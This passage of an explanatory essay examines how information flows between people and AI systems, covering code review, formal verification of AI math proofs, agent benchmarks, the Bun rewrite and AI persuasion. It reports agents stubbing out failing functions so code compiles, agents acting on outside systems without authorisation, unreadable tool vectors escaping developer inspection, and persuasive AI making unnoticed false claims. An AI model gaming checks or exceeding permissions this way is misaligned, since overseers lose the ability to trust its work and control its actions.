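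A short delay and good timing don't show that more information gets through. None of these tests measures how many bits pass from person to model, or whether the two do better work together. A useful trial would give people the café owner's problem, including facts they haven't thought to mention, and compare the plans they make through live conversation with those they make through ordinary chat. Because the owner would still speak at about 13 bits per second, any gain would have to come from using those bits better, or from what the camera shows without her having to say it.

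Sound and video quickly fill the model's context, so very long sessions remain difficult. A poor connection also spoils the conversation, and the company's larger models are still too slow to work this way. *Built in conversational interactivity*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, says the company planned a closed preview, followed by a wider release later in the year.

### Bypassing the body

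Some companies hope to raise the rate at which people can give computers information by reading signals directly from the brain. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, implants fine electrodes that let paralysed people control a cursor by intending to move. Musk has long argued that people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up with AI, and that implants could fix this. Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is trying to build a high-bandwidth connection by less invasive means.

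Implants have already made a great difference for people who can't speak or type. In 2023, a team at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, though it got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, achieved about 97% accuracy with a man who conversed at roughly 32 words a minute. At five characters a word and 1 bit per character, these speeds are about 5 and 3 bits per second. Both are well below the rate of ordinary speech, so these decoders were far too slow to test whether an implant could exceed it.

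In Zheng and Meister's account, an "outer" brain handles the fast, detailed signals of the senses and muscles, while an "inner" brain handles the few bits needed to control behaviour. They therefore expect that an implant that bypassed the fingers and tongue would still be limited by the inner brain's 10 bits per second.

An implant could record more than 10 bits per second from the outer brain. It might pick up the force of a grip or the exact path of an intended movement, which would help someone control a robotic arm. But those details wouldn't tell a system any more about which shifts the café owner wants. As Jiang noted, it is still unknown whether plans or meanings form faster than anyone can express them. To find out, researchers would have to decode a person's intentions before the person attempts a word or a movement, then check that the extra bits were what the person meant.

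Implants might also help by detecting reactions that people don't put into words. If a decoder could tell that the owner had noticed a mistake before she said so, the system could stop and ask. A camera might detect the same reaction from a frown, without surgery. But neither an implant nor a camera could have supplied the technical terms that the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study left out, if the researchers learned those terms only from the agent's first answer.

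## How much can a person take in and check?

A model can write about 12 times as fast as a person reads. If a café owner set ten agents to work on suppliers, prices and shifts, she would need five days without a break to read what they wrote in an hour. She would read only part of it, as any manager does with what the staff write, so the important question is how little she can read and still catch the serious mistakes.

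### Code review under a doubling target

Software companies keep good records of this problem because programmers usually check each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments if necessary and approves it before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

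Among 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of the rise. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

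The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

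For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99, or from 11% to 32% of the total. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

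Reading speed can't explain this, because a change of 61 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes about two minutes to read. The slow part of a review is presumably working out what the change will do to the rest of the program, and reviewers also have their own code to write.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't conclude that human review was unnecessary. If reviewers approve changes without looking closely, the merge rate stays high even if the code is bad. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so the figures don't count undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which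 makes it a favourable case.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers are adapting, describes a split over what to do. One side sees human review as the obstacle to the productivity that AI promised, and the other wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has fully adopted the first view and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans."

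### When checking is cheaper than producing

StrongDM's rule would be reasonable if something else could check the code reliably. Some kinds of work are far easier to check than to produce. Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but confirming the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of similar length, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the primes in a lifetime. The same computer can multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second.

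The number 8,051 determines its factors, so hearing them saves the receiver work but conveys no new information. Someone who trusts the multiplication doesn't need to see the factors, because a yes-or-no answer about whether it came out right carries at most one bit.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. A proof may take years to find, but if it is fully formal, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program can check that it does. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If an AI model proposes an invalid step, a correctly written kernel will reject it. A reader who trusts the kernel has to understand the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, but can skip the proof.

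Automated tests do something similar for ordinary software, but with less certainty, because a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

### Questioning a stronger party

A checker can sometimes do even better by asking questions. Suppose a man can't tell red from green, and a friend claims that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were really identical, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

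$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

After 20 correct answers, he has received 20 bits and has excellent reason to believe her, although he still can't see the difference.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A verifier with little computing power asks unpredictable questions of a prover whose computing power may be unlimited. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. One example is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size.

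These methods depend on a random question being likely to expose a false claim. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so if someone falsely claims that two lines are the same, comparing them at a point picked at random from 1,000 will expose the error at least 99.9% of the time. Shamir's proof turns a claim into statements about polynomials. Like different lines, the different polynomials in the proof agree at relatively few points, so a single false step shows up at almost every point.

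In most work, a mistake in one part doesn't show up in the rest, so a spot check can easily miss it. If one line in a 10,000-line program contains a fatal error, someone who reads 100 lines at random will find it only 1% of the time. Nobody knows how to rewrite a marketing plan so that a mistake in one paragraph spreads to all the others.

The verifier also has to be able to tell whether an answer is right. The man with the balls knows whether he swapped them, but a person who asks for a marketing plan usually has nothing comparable to check it against. The café owner could have software check that a shift plan obeys every rule she has written down, but the software wouldn't catch violations of a rule she forgot to include.

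### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematical results ought to be among the easiest to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the model had received about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. A mathematician who spent a week checking each family would need more than seven years.

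Errors surfaced almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI revised another 14, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share was still about 42% in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust a proof that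 no one has checked.

Two months earlier, in August, OpenAI had published a smaller release of ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Giving 372 families the same attention is a much larger job.

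Without a formal proof, even the people who run a model can misjudge its work. In February, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After expert feedback, the company considered at least five of the proofs likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

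### A correct proof of something else

A Lean proof applies to the Lean code, which may not match the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The mistake is easy to see at $x=0$, where $p(x)$ is 1 but this factorisation gives $-1$. Astra found the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and used it to write a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

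They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. These equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI claims in its paper that it can. On page 95, the paper bounds the size of one function using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

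Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the Lean code states the theorem correctly. But a mathematician who wants to use the bound on page 95 can't rely on the Lean check.

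The three mathematicians also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve even the halting problem in every case. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often the translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong. But it explains why a reader can't hand the comparison to another program and expect certainty.

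### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new. Scientific American reports that one of Astra's results was less novel than it first appeared. People who knew the literature found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

A proof can pass a check and still be hard for people to understand. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the solution in late October, about seven weeks after its release. Hindustan Times describes many recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable.

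The quality of the writing varies. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better.

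OpenAI has been consulting an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which called the release the start of a process because people need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. At 400 words a page, reading the proof would take about 33 hours. The committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, and that may take much longer.

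### Teaching grandmasters without words

Experts may be able to learn what a machine knows if it reaches them in a form they can use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with the chess program AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched its hidden states for patterns associated with a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose. To keep each pattern simple, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values while still fitting the examples.

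They then kept only the patterns that helped another AI system choose good moves and contained something that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For each of these, they picked chess positions that illustrated the idea well.

Four of the world's strongest grandmasters first tried to solve a set of these positions unaided. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, with the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

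| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions seen in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop somewhere else, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's defences, and then retreated it to that square. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea "clever".

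The lesson used very little information. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so specifying one move takes about 5 bits, and a line of ten moves takes about 50. Nobody explained the ideas in prose. Schut and colleagues say that conveying such knowledge might require new language, and that they avoided this need by relying on champions' ability to generalise from examples. A beginner might learn nothing from the same moves.

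The researchers acknowledge that the positions varied in difficulty, and with only 52 answers at each stage, a few unusually easy ones could account for much of the improvement. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The learning was also incomplete. One player found AlphaZero's move for one idea before the lesson but missed the corresponding move afterwards. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final positions but played something else, perhaps out of habit.

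### Hands-on skill through a chat window

Much of what a laboratory technician knows is harder to put into words than a chess move. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots could help beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, including videos, and one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, without a teacher.

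Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate.

The chatbots may have helped modestly. People who had them tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect.

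Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. This fits the idea that people learn a hand movement better from seeing it than from reading about it. But these rankings are participants' opinions, and both groups had access to the videos, so the trial didn't compare video with text. The limits of words also weren't the only obstacle, because the chatbots gave some wrong answers on tasks that needed no manual skill. A better model might have avoided those errors, so we can infer little from the results about what current models could teach.

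### Pictures and displays

A video can show a movement that no one has managed to describe. Text could often convey everything in a diagram, but the diagram can still save the reader work. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued in a 1987 paper that a diagram puts the facts a person needs together, so the person spends less time searching for them.

The café owner's shift plan, for example, might run to 300 words if written out in sentences, and she would have to read them all to see who is free on Tuesday morning. In a timetable, she can look at one column. A tree diagram could also help with the nested arithmetic that models found so hard to put into English, because its branches show which operation belongs inside which.

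The chess study and the laboratory trial are only indirect evidence that showing people information works better than describing it in words. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, and the beginners liked videos, but neither study presented the same content in prose for comparison. A direct test would put the same mistake in a written plan, a timetable and an interactive display, and measure how many readers found it in each.

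Many current models can write a small program as part of an answer, so they can also produce displays that respond to the user. The café owner could move a slider for the number of staff on Saturday and watch the wage bill change. Like the man with the two balls, she would choose the questions, and she might notice an absurd result she would have missed in a paragraph.

Unlike him, she wouldn't know the right answers in advance. A program that contains an error or leaves out the quarrel she never mentioned can still draw a tidy chart.

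## What can a system do if it acts only by writing text?

A language model writes only text, but a computer can run some of that text, such as the program that made the café owner's wage chart or a command that deletes a file, pays an invoice or starts a networked oven. A system that can only write may therefore be able to do whatever software can do, as long as something runs what it writes.

### One tool call, step by step

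Say the café owner asks why her milk bill rose in March. The harness puts her question into the model's context, along with a list of the tools the model may use and a description of what each one does and what inputs it needs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `read_file("invoices/march.csv")`. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because it has only produced more tokens. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and opens the file. It adds the contents to the context as tokens, and the model continues. It may request February's invoices next, run a calculation on both, and then answer.

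An agent repeats this loop, sometimes hundreds of times. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give the approximate length of its context after $t$ tool calls as

$$K_t \approx |q| + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left( |r_i| + |a_i| + |o_i| \right)$$

where $q$ is the task, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ are the agent's reasoning, its request and the tool's result at step $i$, all counted in tokens. In their example of a web-search agent, results made up 96.7% of the context by the fourth step. That is about 29 tokens from tools for every token from the user or the model.

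The owner's question has about 40 characters, so it carries about 40 bits, while a month of invoices may carry thousands of bits. Most of the information the model works with therefore comes from the files. Tools can also provide information that no user has, such as where a program crashes or how warm a fridge is.

Commands can be short because they refer to things that already exist. A 30-character command can rename 10,000 files if the files and the renaming program are already on the computer.

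### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used AI agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments.

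Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Anthropic's Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then wrote a second document describing when the program could safely release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

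None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's tests and worked through the failures in the same way. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner accepted a change that added more than a million lines.

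He had set up about 50 workflows, each a loop of this kind, and spent most of the time reading their output and correcting the loops. How much information did he supply? If he had typed at ten bits per second throughout the three-hour discussion, he would have contributed

$$3 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 = 108{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

and the real figure must be lower, since Claude did some of the talking. The Zig code, at 40 characters a line and 1 bit per character, held about 21 million bits, or 200 times as much. The 60,624 tests would add about as much again if each took ten lines. These are rough figures, because code may be more or less predictable than English prose. But even if Sumner had typed instructions for eight hours a day on all eleven days, he would have supplied only about 3 million bits.

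Such a short instruction was enough because the Zig code already determined almost everything the new program should do. Sumner also asked for a translation as close to the original as possible, which ruled out most design choices, and the model could already use both languages. In Shannon's terms, there was little uncertainty about the Rust version once the Zig version was known, much as "same as yesterday" is enough for a mechanic who was there yesterday. People had spent about five years writing that information into files, so it no longer had to pass through a chat window.

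The other essential part was the tests, which were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check either version of Bun. On one platform, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. When a test failed, it produced a message showing where the program had gone wrong. This was far more useful than just a pass or fail, and no person had to read the message.

Short instructions still went wrong where they left a choice open. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

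The tests missed some faults that the rewrite introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the code added a file to a list inside a check. The check always runs in Zig, but its Rust replacement was removed from the released version, so the released program no longer added the file.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using its model. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Nobody has tested the time estimate, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found outside evidence that the result works. He searched the installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

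Few projects start with a complete working example and a million checks, and the café owner's shift plan has neither.

### How far agents get on their own

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so nobody could rely on it to complete one unsupervised.

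One engineer watched over the Bun port, and the agents divided it into thousands of small pieces that a compiler or test could check, so it doesn't extend this measurement to three years of work.

Office work can be harder to divide. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 tasks, on computers set up like a real person's, with documents, email, bank records and unfinished work. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses through an old web portal by following a PDF guide, finding the right amounts among the receipts, and looking up employee details in an earlier claim. While it is working, a new email changes the task. When two records disagree, it should ask the user, who is played by another model.

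Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the strict score requires all of them. In June, the best system, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of tasks in full, though it earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The strict score is demanding. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the rest, would complete a task with probability

$$0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$$

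Tasks that took people more than 163 minutes defeated every model in the comparison of task lengths.

Scores have risen since then. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports 35.2% full completion with Claude Opus 5, and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 30.6% for a model trained specifically to operate computers. The test changed between June and August, so part of the rise may come from changes to the tasks. Some other published scores can't be compared with these, such as those in *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses only the 82 tasks that run without an internet connection.

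XLANG Lab says the agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, not because they were bad at clicking or coding. Less than 7% of their effort went into recovering from mistakes or repairing them. One agent noticed that the disk had about 398 megabytes left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Agents can also do harm beyond the user's computer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation.

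On shorter tasks, agents' success depends heavily on the device. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in November on 300 tasks that take people a little over three minutes on average, giving the agents only screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, three leading models did better than people, but on iPhones the best model completed 41.7% and people about 75%. The researchers note that adding a calendar entry takes one dialogue box on a desktop but may take scrolling wheels and an on-screen keyboard on a phone. They built the software for 60% of the tasks, so performance on commercial apps could differ.

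### Screens and direct interfaces

An agent that works through the screen receives a picture, writes a command such as "click at 640, 412", and receives another picture showing the result. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes nearly 50 million bits to store uncompressed. The agent may need only to check whether a box is ticked, which software can often report in a few words.

Wang and colleagues built a system that lets a model choose among three ways of using a computer. The model can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. It can write code, which suits work such as raising 500 prices in a spreadsheet by 5%. Or it can use the accessibility interface, which programs provide for screen readers and other aids for disabled people. This interface describes in text each control's name, its value and what a user can do with it. In one call, the model can check a particular box, wait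 until it is checked, and receive a short list of what has changed.

Switching between these methods can cause misplaced clicks, because a command sent through the accessibility interface may open a window over the spot where the agent was about to click. The system therefore compares the current layout with the last screenshot just before each click. If they differ, it blocks the click and sends the agent a new screenshot.

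With Claude Opus 5, the system completed 3.76 percentage points more of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks than the same model did on the official leaderboard, at 20% lower cost. Other parts of the setup also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working outside the screen. In a more closely matched test with GPT-6 Astra, the system earned 3.55 points more partial credit than an existing tool, but that tool also offered all three methods. These results favour a well-designed mixture of methods, but they don't measure how much worse a system does when it can use only the screen.

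Direct access also has gaps. Developers decide what a program exposes, and a drawing or a game may expose nothing. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5, which did 78% of its work through code and files, was weaker when a constraint appeared only on the screen. Almost all software made for people has a screen interface, so an agent that can use a screen doesn't have to wait for someone to build a better connection.

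### Tool results without words

Even a direct interface usually returns text, often far more than the agent needs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent looking up a racing driver's birth year must first find his name. The search returns pages of race details, but only the name affects what the agent does next.

Their system turns each result into 128 vectors, which take the place of word embeddings in the agent's input. A small language model reads the task, the agent's latest reasoning and the tool's result. A second network converts its hidden states into vectors the agent can use. In training, the agent sees the full text on one run and the vectors on another. The training adjusts the compressor to reduce

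$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{latent}})$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{latent}}$ are the probabilities the agent gives to its possible next actions in the two cases. A second term rewards the compressor when the agent takes the action recorded in the training data. The agent's own weights stay fixed.

The method cut the agents' token use by 70 to 89% and their running time by 24 to 56% on four sets of factual questions, with two pairs of open models. Accuracy rose in every case, and on one set the share of exactly correct answers went from 21.5% to 23.5%.

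The vectors can't contain more information about the race than the search results did, so the improvement must come from what the compressor leaves out or how it presents the rest. Two other tests are consistent with this. When the compressor was given the search results without the task or the agent's reasoning, the share of correct answers fell to 18.3%, lower than with the full text. On a measure that gives partial credit, eight vectors did about as well as the full text. Choosing what to keep seems to matter more here than how many numbers a vector can store.

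Liu and colleagues tested the method only on web searches, where much of the text is irrelevant. A compiler error may depend on a single character, and it is unclear whether the vectors would preserve it. The tools still produce text, which the compressor has to read. Developers can't read the vectors, just as they can't read hidden messages between models, though the harness could log the original results.

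### Acting through people

A system without a tool for some job can ask a person to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems and people persuade others in writing, using four experiments that involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in agreement, in points, compared with people who had chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

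| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system and studied what it would have written in their place.

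The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it produces text. Debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took 95 seconds, which is about 3 bits per second. The AI systems wrote 294 words and began almost at once. Reading 294 words at 233 words a minute takes about 76 seconds, so in these conversations the reader was slower than the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' message length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

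The slower systems also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37 for the faster ones. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants rarely noticed falsehoods, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. The faster systems were therefore more persuasive, but they did not necessarily leave people better informed.

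Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The chat software also put the human persuaders at some disadvantage, because it didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

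Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was there a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they had little at stake. Giving up 21 pence of a bonus is a much smaller decision than changing jobs, and a friend or a doctor might have been more persuasive than a stranger.

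### Out of reach of a command

A system can use text to operate a machine only if someone has built one for the job. It can order an engine part or run a factory's cutting tool with a command. It can't free a rusted bolt in a cramped engine unless a capable robot is there, and so far the robots trained on video have picked up and placed single objects on a table. The system can tell a person how to free the bolt, but the work then depends on the person's skill, as it did for the beginners in the laboratory trial.

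Speed is a separate limit. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token command takes a fifth of a second to write, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than five metres in that time. OSWorld 2.0 includes a milder example, a booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving, so a click aimed from the last screenshot may miss. A model can often avoid the delay by writing a program that reacts faster than it can, much as a thermostat or a car's anti-lock brakes make each adjustment without a written command. The program can handle situations its writer foresaw, but anything unexpected has to wait for the model or a person.

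Tools also return only what an instrument measured or somebody recorded. The driver's engine may rattle without setting off any fault code. The café's files show who worked last Saturday, but an agent won't know that two of the staff have fallen out unless someone tells it.
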